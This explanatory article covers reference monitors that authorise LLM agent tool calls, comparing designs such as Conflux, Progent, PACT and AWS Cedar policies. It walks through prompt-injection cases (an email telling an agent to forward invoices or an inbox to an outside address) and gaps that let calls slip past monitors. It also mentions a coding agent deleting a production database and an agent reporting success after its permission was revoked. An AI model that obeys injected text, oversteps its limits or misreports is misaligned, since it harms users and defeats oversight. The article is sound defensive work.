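# Reference monitors for LLM agent tool calls: authorisation at the moment of action, with visibility and consent checked separately

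## Agents, tool calls and reference monitors

A reference monitor is a part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, and lets through only those allowed by a record of permissions. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Researchers have recently applied it to LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions that other software carries out. An agent may send email, change a customer's record or deploy new code. Text written by strangers can sway the model's choice, and the software that acts on that choice often holds passwords and keys, so a monitor for agents sits between the model and the software.

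### From request to effect

A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with given arguments. Another program reads the request and runs the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this to developers as a contract between their application and the model, under which the model "never runs anything on its own".

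An example in Anthropic's documentation shows the loop. A user wants to know the weather where they are. The model emits a call to a location tool, and the developer's code runs it and returns "San Francisco, CA". The model then emits a call to a weather tool with that city as the argument, the code runs that too, and the model uses the result to write its answer.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines and return their results within the same response. A developer can check a client tool call before executing it, but the developer's code cannot intervene between a server tool call and its execution, so the provider must do any checking at that point.

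The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. This recommendation is a "should", so an application can depart from it and still conform to the standard. The draft of *Tool calls* in AG-UI, a protocol that links agents to the applications people see, says "the agent proposes, the application disposes". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that act on the world.

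A tool call's effect is the change it makes outside the agent, such as a sent message or an altered record. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked for the task, the component that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. In an ordinary web application, a person logs in and presses a button, and the request that reaches the server corresponds fairly closely to what the person did. A service called by an agent receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but neither establishes whether anyone wanted that particular action.

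The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations. Surapani and colleagues extend the term to five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools at the end of the chain. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's *Conflux* (2026), a design for an agent monitor, extends it to any user or agent that can author information, and attributes the contents of a document or database to whoever wrote them. The *Conflux* usage is more helpful for what follows. An inbox is a single tool, but its contents come from many people, most of whom hold no permissions over the owner's affairs, and a system that treats the inbox as one party cannot tell them apart. So a principal here means a person, organisation or agent whose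 identity is known and who can hold permissions or supply information.

### Borrowed authority

The user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of every document or tool result all reach the model as text. Prompt injection exploits this. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define it as an input that causes the model to treat data as an instruction, or that lets data select a tool, a recipient or a step in the plan. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the model calls the mail tool to do this, the mail software sends the invoices with the user's own credentials, so the attacker needs no stolen password and every component downstream of the model works as intended.

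Security people recognised the pattern long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

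The compiler was authorised to write to the billing file, but the user was not. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it for them. Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse only the billing file's name, but the directory contains other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler each time a new one appeared. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who invoked it, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name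 a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not have the compiler write to it.

Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gains the use of the human user's authority. The comparison seems right, though an argument's source is harder to trace in an agent. Tymshare's compiler received the dangerous file name through a known channel, so a programmer could tell which argument came from the user. A language model mixes all its inputs before it produces any argument, so the recipient of a message might derive from the user's request, from a document, or from both, and inspecting the finished call will not show which. To trace the source, a system has to keep its own record, outside the model, of who supplied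 what the model has read. This record is usually called provenance.

The analogy also has a limit because, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt observe, an adversary may use authority it already holds. If a colleague with full rights to send those invoices out had written the malicious message, forwarding them might still harm the company. But the colleague would not have borrowed any authority, so a defence against confused deputies would have no basis for blocking the action.

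### Permission granted at the start

Most software that acts for people asks for permission once, in advance. Under OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act on an account held with another, the user signs in, sees a list of what the application asks for, and agrees. The application then receives a token that carries one or more scopes, such as reading or sending mail. MCP includes an authorisation layer built on OAuth 2.1, although IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a consultancy's guide, notes that the layer is optional. A session allowlist works similarly on the user's own machine. The user of a coding agent tells the program once that it may run certain commands without asking, and the program keeps the list until the session ends.

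Such grants limit what an agent can do. A token with a read-only scope, for example, cannot send anything, however badly the model behaves. EMILIA Protocol's *MCP authorization best practices* distinguishes whether a client may call a tool at all, which a scope settles, from whether a named person approved this call with these arguments. The guide comes from a vendor, and vendors have an incentive to point out gaps, but the distinction holds because some facts relevant to approval cannot be known when the task begins.

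The arguments of a tool call may depend on the result of an earlier call. In the weather example, the agent learned the city for the second call only when the first call returned. A wrong city does little harm, but an agent may get the recipient of a message or the account number for a payment in the same way. A user who agrees in advance that an agent may send mail has therefore approved a kind of action before its details are known.

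When a user grants an agent permission to send mail, nobody knows what the agent will later read. At that point, the user may be the only influence on the agent. An hour later, the agent may have read forty messages from thirty people, any of whom may have shaped its next call, but the token's scope has not changed.

The permissions can change too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which the approver then revokes. The software package, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a check for changes to the package finds none. The service deploys the package, and the agent reports success on a task it no longer had permission to finish. The agent's permission is an example of stale authority, which was valid when the system checked it but has lapsed by the time the action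 takes effect.

Standing permission is still useful. Santos-Grueiro accepts even an "Allow Always" rule as a valid grant if the record of the rule explicitly states a scope that covers all of the operation's input, and if the issuer derives from that record a separate claim for each particular effect. Software should check such a rule as one of the facts in a later decision, rather than treat the earlier grant as the decision itself.

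### The monitor and its three requirements

The Air Force's problem in 1972 was what its consultants called the malicious user. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everyone inside to the highest level of secret it held. That was expensive, and it gave no protection once people with different clearances, some of them able to write and run their own programs, shared the system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer. Picture a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, a device, another program), and in each cell the privileges that the subject has over the object. A reference monitor enforces that table, and the hardware and software that implement it must meet three requirements:

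- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

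Anderson shows how a real system failed all three requirements for a reference monitor. On the Honeywell 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system tamper-proof, since several teams had already broken into it.

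The same test rules out some popular arrangements for agents. Instructing the model never to send mail outside the company does not create a reference monitor, because the text the model reads can change its behaviour and nobody can analyse a large language model completely. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that training or prompting a model to resist injection remains a probabilistic defence, and that attackers who adapt to it can get through. A check on the mail tool alone fails the requirement of constant invocation if the agent can also send mail from a command line. Anderson also made clear that a monitor depends on the system having correctly identified its users and on someone having protected the machine and its communication lines. A monitor for agents depends on the same things, and may also need information about who wrote what the agent has read.

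Saltzer and Schroeder generalised Anderson's second requirement three years later into a design principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object for authority. They regarded it as the main foundation of a protection system and meant it to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. Under a companion principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that no rule permits. They preferred this default because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in unnoticed.

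Saltzer and Schroeder attached a caution to complete mediation that applies directly to agents. Designers often want to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised treating every such proposal with scepticism. If the authority changes, the system has to update every remembered result. A session allowlist is a remembered result, and so, in effect, is a scoped token. They offered all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer may still store results, but has to show how a change of permission will reach them.

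### Between the check and the effect

This caution guards against what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which the facts behind a permission change after the system checks it but before the operation happens. For example, many operating systems check a user's permission when a program opens a file and do not repeat the check for each later read. If the owner removes a colleague from the access list while the colleague has the file open, the colleague's program can carry on reading. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss almost exactly this situation and acknowledge that it has no comfortable answer. Letting the colleague finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file holds sensitive data, but cutting the colleague off at once may badly disrupt their work.

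Minutes or hours can pass between an authorisation check and the agent's action. In that time the agent does things that make the earlier decision doubtful, such as reading new material and settling the arguments of its tool calls. The proposal is therefore to check at action time, the last moment when the system can still withhold the effect. The next section explains how a monitor reaches a decision at that moment and how it keeps the gap from reopening between the decision and the effect.

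An agent's action may need more than permission, because it can also expose information or affect someone who has a right to refuse. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt check authorisation, visibility and consent separately, and all three checks must pass. They also check what each principal may read and the arguments of the call. Authorisation means that the principals behind an action have permission to perform it now. Visibility means that the people who would see the action, or the data in it, are allowed to see them. Consent means that someone entitled to agree to this particular disclosure or effect has done so on record.

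## How a monitor decides a single tool call

The simplest monitor checks each call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that runs outside the agent's code, in a gateway that intercepts each tool request and either passes it on or refuses it. Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or in ordinary English, which the service translates into Cedar.

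AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only one user, John, may operate. The rule permits a call when the tool is the refund tool, the sign-in token bears John's username and the amount is less than 500. The policy engine allows a call only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The stated limit is "$500 or less", so the engine would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusal as the default with this sort of mistake in mind, because a user like John will notice a wrongful refusal and complain.

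*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research monitor that also applies forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule permits. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, alice. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com, and the model calls the email tool to do so. By then the monitor's rules permit reading twenty recent emails and sending a Slack message to alice, but no rule permits sending email. The monitor blocks the call and returns an error explaining why, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

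Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies similar rules on a developer's own machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first checks rules that deny a call, then rules that require it to ask the user, then rules that allow the call, and it stops at the first match. A narrow permission therefore cannot make an exception to a broad prohibition. Instructions in a prompt may change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. If the user changes a rule while the agent is working, the new rule applies from the next tool call.

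Matching on the text of a command is fragile. A rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A monitor can check the numeric amount in a refund tool call much more easily than it can check a line of shell script.

Even with a well-designed tool, a rule may also lack information about where an argument came from. Under AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the context available to a rule includes only the tool's input parameters. Suppose John's agent reads an email in which a customer demands a $450 refund, and the model calls the refund tool for that amount. The user is John and the amount is under the limit, so the rule permits the call, just as it would if John had asked for the refund himself. To treat the two cases differently, the monitor needs a record of where the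 amount came from.

### Who influenced the call

Conflux, the design by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, keeps such a record. Its small kernel, ITES (influence tracking with extrapolated security), never consults the model. It permits an action only if every principal whose information influenced the action has permission to perform it. These permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so ITES needs no policy language of its own.

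In the rule, an action *a* is a kind of operation, such as updating a customer record, without its argument values. P(u, a) holds when the access-control system currently authorises principal *u* to perform *a*. A data object *d* may be a prompt, a document or the output of a tool, and its author set A(d) contains the principals recorded as its authors. If none are recorded, A(d) contains only a marker for "unknown".

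An execution *e* is a sequence of reads, model calls and actions. Its Principal Context, PC(e), is the union of the author sets of everything it has taken in, and a single unknown author makes the whole context unknown. Anything the execution produces inherits the whole context. If the agent summarises a report by Ben, Ben is still recorded as a source of the summary, even if the model has rewritten every word. This rule is crude, since much of what an agent reads has no bearing on what it does next, but the monitor cannot reliably determine which inputs mattered.

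The decision context adds the principals recorded for the action's authority-bearing arguments, which are the arguments that determine what the action does and to what:

DC(e, a) = PC(e) ∪ Prov(a)

Here Prov(a) is that further set of principals. It can matter when a value reaches the call from outside the execution that proposed the call, because the value brings its own provenance. ITES permits *a* only if DC(e, a) is known and non-empty, and P(u, a) holds for every *u* in DC(e, a) at dispatch, when the system sends the call to the tool.

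Equivalently, each principal in the decision context has a set of actions it may perform, and an action satisfies the rule exactly when it belongs to all of these sets, so the agent's effective authority is their intersection. Adding a principal to the context can remove actions from the intersection but can never add any, even if that principal has broad permissions. Reading a document from someone with few permissions can therefore greatly reduce what the agent may do.

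If the context contains an unknown author, the kernel refuses the call because it has no permissions to look up for that author. The context must also be non-empty. Any condition holds for every member of an empty set, so without this requirement a call with no recorded influences would pass automatically.

The monitor's decision depends on the provenance record staying accurate when people copy text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a trusted employee, Ava, who pastes an attacker's text into a new document. If the system lists only Ava as the author, the kernel doesn't count the attacker among the context's authors and may permit an action that it should have refused. They therefore assume no-laundering, which means that an object's author set always includes every author of its direct sources. The provenance store has to guarantee this because the authorisation rule cannot.

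### From proposal to dispatch

When an agent reads an object in Conflux, the application adds the object and its recorded authors to the execution. The untrusted model then proposes one or more actions.

The monitor evaluates the concrete action and its argument values. A model's output often includes an explanation too, such as "updating the record, as Ava asked", but the explanation may be mistaken, or an attacker may have dictated it. Conflux determines who influenced a call from its records of provenance, context and policy. The model's explanation cannot remove a principal from the decision context or count as an approval.

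After deriving the decision context, the monitor separately checks authorisation, arguments, read access, visibility and consent. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call these checks policy ports. If the call fails any check, the monitor blocks it and names the rule responsible. Passing one check does not make up for failing another, so the monitor blocks a call that lacks permission even if consent is recorded.

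*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agents that run unattended, also separates the checks but divides them differently. The host program checks that a request has the right fields, that the things it names exist, that the agent may request this effect, and that a person has approved exactly this effect. A request to publish grades may have the right fields and name a real course, yet fail because the agent has no right to publish grades. Even with that right, the request fails if a score has changed since the teacher approved the request.

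When every Conflux port allows the call, the monitor issues a decision certificate. The certificate ties the permit to fingerprints of the action and the decision context, the branch of the agent's work that proposed the action, and the policy versions in force. Just before dispatch, the mediation service derives the decision again and compares it with the certificate. It refuses the call if the policy has changed, the certificate came from another branch, or the agent tries to reuse a single-use grant.

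The recheck would achieve little if permissions could change between it and the dispatch. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore require either that no policy change can occur between the two steps or that the dispatch fails if the policy version has changed. They list closing the remaining gap, between the recheck and the tool call's effect, as an open engineering task.

The certificate can expose a stale decision or an altered argument, but it carries no cryptographic key, so a process able to rewrite both the certificate and the action could defeat it. The present runtime also does not guarantee that the executed action matches the authorised one in every detail, including default values that the tool's schema fills in. For example, if a call omits a "notify customer" field and the tool defaults it to yes, the customer gets a message that no port checked.

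The certificate also records different things from the approval in the UT Austin slides. In the slides, a person approves a digest of one exact request, and the approval works once and expires after fifteen minutes. The request includes preconditions, which for a make-up quiz are that no student has attempted it and nobody has published it. The program tests the preconditions again at execution and prepares a fresh request if one has failed. Conflux's certificate has no field for such preconditions, so if a student started the quiz after the check, the certificate would still match as long as nobody's permissions had changed. An organisation would probably want to recheck both permissions and preconditions.

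### Ava's request and Ben's report

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt illustrate the rule with an office task. Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the remediation status from a report that Ben wrote. Ava's request determines the tool and the record, and Ben's report supplies only the status. A system that refused every argument taken from a document would block this task. ITES accepts the value from the report, then checks both Ava's and Ben's permissions. The paper doesn't specify those permissions, so the table below uses invented ones.

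| Action | Ava | Ben | With both in the decision context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a customer record | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Issue a refund | Yes | No | Refused |
| Close a repair ticket | No | Yes | Refused |

The execution starts with Ava's request, so its Principal Context is {Ava}. The agent reads the report and the context becomes {Ava, Ben}. The model proposes an update that sets the customer's status to "complete". Ava is recorded as the source of the customer's identity and Ben as the source of the status, so the decision context is also {Ava, Ben}. Both have permission to update customer records. If the other ports also allow the update, the monitor issues a certificate. If the recheck then finds that nothing has changed, the application sends the update.

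Suppose Ben is a contractor who may write reports but not touch customer records, so the first row has "Yes" for Ava and "No" for Ben. The agent reads the same report and the model proposes the same call. P(Ava, update) holds but P(Ben, update) does not, so the monitor refuses the call. The refusal does not depend on whether Ben's report is accurate.

In a third version, Ben has permission when the model proposes the update. Every port allows it, and the certificate records version 41 of the access policy. An administrator then withdraws Ben's permission, which changes the policy to version 42. The report, the customer and the status have not changed, but the recheck finds that the policy version no longer matches and that P(Ben, update) is now false, so the application does not send the call. If the application had checked only when the model proposed the update, it would have relied on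 a permission Ben no longer had.

In the design as described, any new policy version invalidates the certificate, even one that concerns neither Ava nor Ben. The application could presumably then request a fresh decision, which should be quick because the kernel calls neither the model nor the network.

The rule descends from Biba's 1970s low-water-mark policy, which lowers a program's integrity level when it reads less trustworthy data. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe their rule as a version that keeps track of who the principals are. That might help in the table's example, where Ava may issue refunds and Ben may close tickets. Neither ranks above the other, so a single scale of trust would misrepresent one of them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add that LOMAC, which brought Biba's policy to commodity computers, faced the same tension between security and usefulness.

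### Permission to influence and permission to act

The same rule can stop a prompt injection without recognising it as one. In another of Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's examples, Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, which she has permission to do. If the agent has also read a document from outside the organisation, the document's author joins the decision context. That author has no permission to create events in the organisation's calendar, so the monitor refuses. It would also refuse if the document were harmless, which is a substantial drawback because much useful work starts from material that outsiders wrote. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that the design can refuse legitimate tasks, but make no claim about how often.

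ITES has one relation, P(u, a), for both performing an action and influencing it. If Ben lacks permission to update customer records but the organisation wants his reports to feed them, the direct remedy is to give him that permission. He could then presumably update the records himself, without Ava, which is more power than the task requires. Administrators tired of refusals might grant such permissions freely, and the intersection would then protect less.

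Ava could also read the report and type the status into her own request. The agent would then read only Ava's words, and a provenance store with no record of the report would list her as their only author. If Ava has verified the status, this may be what the organisation wants, because she has taken responsibility for it. But the records would look the same if she had copied an attacker's text without thinking. The no-laundering condition forbids such copying, although a provenance store can hardly detect a source when a person has read it and typed in the content themselves.

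Delegation would be a cleaner remedy. Under the Conflux specification, Ava could grant Ben authority for one operation on one resource with particular arguments. The grant could expire, be revocable and work only once, and it could never exceed Ava's own authority. Ben's report could then contribute to this one update without Ben gaining general access to customer records. However, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have specified delegation and checked it only in finite models. At runtime, ITES denies delegation operations, so permission comes only from explicit entries in the access-control system.

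A monitor can also apply different rules to different arguments of the same call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not influence the recipient. A monitor that can only allow or forbid the page's influence on the whole call must either block a legitimate request or let an attacker redirect the email.

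The monitor PACT gives each argument of a tool call a role. Recipients, web addresses and endpoints are targets, and the text of a message is content. Other roles cover commands, credentials, the selection of an object, and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Each value also has a trust level based on its source. From most to least trusted, the sources are trusted constants, the user, tool outputs and external material. A value made from several sources takes the lowest of their levels, and PACT records all of its origins. Before the call runs, PACT checks that each value meets the minimum trust level for its role. If a user asks an agent to send their boss a summary of a web page, the boss's address comes from the user and passes as a target, and the summary comes from the web and passes as content. If the page supplies a different address, that value is external and falls below the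 minimum for a target, so PACT blocks the call.

Conflux also checks arguments, but these checks add further restrictions. A permission to update customer records doesn't specify which customers, so a separate port checks each principal against each authority-bearing argument. If Ben may work only on his own clients' records, that port would block an update drawn from his report to anybody else's. PACT, by contrast, could accept Ben's value for the status field whether or not he had any permissions, if somebody had labelled that field as content. A status is hard to label because it reads like information but may trigger a payment or close an account. Both designs depend on someone having marked the arguments correctly, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that their check misses any authority-bearing argument that the tool's schema fails to mark as such.

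Even perfect labels on a call's arguments would not cover the choice of tool. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only arguments from trusted sources. Conflux's provenance model likewise represents influence on values but not on the choice of a tool, recipient or next step. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires an authority check on the invocation itself, as well as on the protected fields and any payload that the receiving tool will interpret.

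### The order of reads

Each new principal in the context can only reduce what an agent may do, so the order of the agent's actions matters. For example, an agent may have to create an event for Ava and read an outsider's document. The monitor permits the event if the agent creates it before reading the document, because the document's author is not yet in the context. After the agent has read the document, the monitor blocks the event. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call choosing this order "exposure planning".

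In their fuller example, principal A may read document dA and perform action a1, while principal B may read document dB and perform action a2. Neither may perform the other's action. The task requires a1 using dA and a2 using dB. If the agent reads both documents before acting, its context is {A, B}. B's presence rules out a1 and A's rules out a2, so the agent can perform neither action.

They recommend reading dA, performing a1, then reading dB and performing a2, and describe this plan as admissible so long as neither action needs the other principal's data. It seems to need a further condition, because A remains in the context after a1. In a single continuous execution, the context is {A, B} by the time the agent reaches a2, so changing the order makes a1 admissible but their own rule still forbids a2.

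The agent can perform both actions if it isolates them in two branches, which it starts from the original request before reading either document. One branch reads dA and performs a1 with only A added to its context, and the other reads dB and performs a2 with only B added. Conflux supports branches that share an unchangeable parent and cannot use one another's certificates. The requester is in both contexts, so they must have permission for both actions. The branches must also not influence each other. If the result of reading dA decides whether the other branch performs a2, then A has influenced a2 through a kind of choice that the provenance model does not yet represent.

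Isolation cannot help when a single action has to combine both documents. The action's decision context must then contain both principals, neither of whom may perform the other's action. No ordering or branching changes that. The organisation would have to change somebody's permissions or do without the action.

A planner could automatically search for a good order of reads and actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define a plan as a finite tree of reads and actions, and score it by counting new principals, sensitive reads, irreversible effects and branches. Limiting the length of plans makes their number finite, so if any permitted plan completes the task, there is one with the lowest score. They have checked this in finite models but do not have a working language-model planner that finds such a plan. Conflux checks every action again at dispatch whatever plan the agent follows, so a poor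 plan may fail to complete the task but does not give anyone additional authority.

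## Why authorisation, visibility and consent are separate questions

Ava and Ben may both have permission to send service reports to customers. Their permissions do not determine whether a particular customer should see a particular page, or whether a person quoted on that page has agreed to its release. Conflux uses separate visibility and consent checks for those questions. Each check concerns a different relationship, and the people who can change the result differ from check to check.

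| Check | What it is about | Who decides | Record the monitor consults | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Principals and an action | The organisation | The access-control system | An administrator changes a permission, or another principal influences the action |
| Read access | A principal and an input | Whoever controls the document | The document's access list | The controller adds or removes a reader |
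| Visibility | Data and an audience | Whoever sets the disclosure rules for the data | Labels on the data and rules about audiences | Somebody edits the data or adds a recipient |
| Consent | A person and one disclosure or effect | That person | The consent record | The person agrees or withdraws, or the agreement expires |

The formal model of Conflux has relations for permissions, authorship and read access, but none for who may see an action's output or who has agreed to the action. The table's entries for visibility and consent are therefore a reasonable interpretation of the design rather than part of its specification. An organisation that adopts Conflux will have to supply its own records of visibility and consent, and its consent records are probably worse than its records of file permissions.

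### What comes in and what goes out

Read access covers the material an agent takes in on someone's behalf, while visibility covers what other people see as a result of the agent's action. The two are easy to confuse because both concern who sees what.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a legal research agent that helps an attorney on Monday with a brief involving a sealed witness identity. On Friday, while answering an unrelated question from an attorney on a different case team, the agent mentions the witness. A check on reading alone would find nothing wrong, because the agent had good reason to read the name on Monday. The failure was disclosing it on Friday to an attorney who should not have heard it.

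The final audience can also be acceptable when the reading is not. For example, a clinic's receptionist might ask an agent to open a consultant's letter and forward a summary to the patient, who is entitled to see the letter although the receptionist is not. Conflux therefore does not let visibility override read access.

Both checks are separate from whether a tool appears in the list that the model receives. Conflux handles that through a mechanism called restriction, which limits a planner to operations declared for the task and prevents untrusted data from adding to them. Leaving the mail tool off the list prevents all email, but when the tool is included, the list does not control who may receive which message.

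### One message, three refusals

Suppose Ava asks an agent to send a customer, Carla, an extract of Ben's repair report. The extract quotes Dina, who works for a supplier and saw the fault happen. The company requires a permission to write to customers, has rules about which customers may see which findings, and releases a person's statement only if that person agrees. The agent sends the extract if Ava and Ben both have the permission, Carla may see everything in it, and Dina has agreed.

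Suppose Ava has moved to another team and lost her permission to write to customers. Carla is still allowed to see the extract, and Dina still agrees. A manager who considers only whether Carla should have it will say yes, and a system that stores a single answer will then let Ava send it. If the manager says no because of Ava, the same system will record that Carla should not have the extract and will also block a colleague who does have permission to send it.

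In another version, Ava has permission to write to customers and Dina has agreed, but the extract includes a paragraph about a fault at a competitor's site, which Carla may not see. Approving the message on the basis of Ava's permission would reveal the fault to Carla. Refusing it would hold back the whole extract, when cutting that paragraph would make it safe to send. Conflux has a redaction step that prepares a separate view of an event for each audience without copying the hidden fields. The monitor would have to check the shortened extract afresh, and Dina's agreement might not cover it, depending on whether she agreed to release her statement or only the original extract.

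Dina may have changed her mind even though the permissions and the audience are in order. Approval from a senior manager would override her. A plain no would send Ava to an administrator, but only Dina can give the missing consent, and perhaps nobody has asked her. "Not yet" is a useful answer here, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a future interface that could return "pending" as well as "allow" or "deny".

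A filter that read only the text of these messages could not distinguish between them. A member of Siu's team went through all 45 injection tasks in two security benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and invented a plausible situation for each in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. Forwarding a security code to an outsider, for example, might be theft or a favour to a partner. Invented situations cannot show how often such requests occur, but they show that the wording of an action is not enough to decide whether to allow it.

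### All the checks must pass

Conflux combines the checks with "and":

permit = authorisation ∧ arguments ∧ read access ∧ visibility ∧ consent

Dina's agreement therefore cannot restore Ava's permission, and Ava's permission cannot stand in for Dina's agreement.

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language that works similarly on a very similar task. An agent has to send Alice the public fields of a confidential report, once. The mail rule accepts only data labelled Public, which a trusted tool produces by selecting the approved fields. The user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application must both allow a message to Alice's address in a designated directory. The application can also require a reviewer to approve the exact call.

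The monitor blocks the raw report even if the reviewer approves sending it, because approval does not change the report's label. It blocks a public summary addressed to a stranger because the recipient is not permitted. It also blocks a second copy to Alice because the first used up the quota. Raising the quota would not be enough to send the second copy, since the reviewer's approval was valid for only one use. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a data label is only part of what determines authorisation.

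Combining separate answers can fail because each may be true of a different thing. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, an approver gives approval 3 while a ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it, but approval 3 stays live. A monitor that checks separately for a live approval and a current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. The same problem could affect Dina if she agreed to one draft of the extract and the visibility check passed a later one. Conflux's certificate ties its decision to one exact action, but that would protect Dina only if the record of her consent also specifies the draft.

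Siu and colleagues object to independent checks for a different reason. They divide security into four properties: whether the source of a command may issue it, whether the agent's overall task has approval, whether each action serves that task, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. They argue that a system must check these together, because an action that serves an unapproved task passes the third check. Passing that check alone doesn't justify the action, but if the system requires every check to pass, the second check still blocks it.

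Their division does identify a problem that checks on authorisation, visibility and consent would miss. In one of their examples, a coding agent told to fix a storage overflow deletes the production database. The engineer may well have permission to delete it, the deletion discloses no information, and perhaps nobody else needs to consent, but the engineer didn't want the database deleted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept a similar limit, arguing that permissions alone cannot determine which of several actions is right when the same people may perform all of them.

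### Why a message counts as a disclosure

In the example, Ava could lose her right to send the extract only because the company has a permission for writing to customers. Conflux, as specified, has no such permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat a message as a disclosure, subject to visibility and consent, and exempt it from the intersection rule.

They give little explanation, but one reason may be that their permissions leave out an operation's arguments. "Update a customer record" already describes much of what will happen, whereas "send a message" covers both a lunch invitation and a leaked contract. The difference lies in the content and the recipient, which the visibility check examines. The intersection rule would also be very restrictive for messages. An agent that had read a customer's email could not reply, because the customer has no permission to send mail from the company's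 account.

The exemption leaves a gap. One of the AgentDojo attacks that Siu and colleagues list tells the agent to send a colleague a link to an outside site. The attacker supplied the link, so it isn't secret, and the colleague is allowed to see it. A visibility rule designed to protect confidential data would let the message through, and nobody's consent seems to be needed. Requiring a message permission would stop it, because the attacker doesn't have one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their guarantee about authority excludes messages and that covering them would require such a permission for each principal. An organisation might reasonably require one for messages to new recipients and rely on the visibility check for ordinary replies.

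A disclosure is also hard to undo. An administrator can often restore a customer record after a bad update, but nobody can make Carla forget what she has read. Santos-Grueiro's design checks an effect when a service makes it permanent. It excludes information that has already got out, and Santos-Grueiro notes that a disclosure made at dispatch needs a check at dispatch. If the agent's query to an outside service contains Dina's statement, the service has the statement as soon as the query arrives, even if the service then changes nothing.

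### Can consent supply authority?

In Conflux, the consent check can only block an action. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of a task that needs information from both Ava and Ben, where Ava consents to the action and Ben holds the permission for it. The agent may act on Ava's information alone or on both together, but not on Ben's alone. Their example does not specify whether Ava also has the permission, but under the intersection rule she must.

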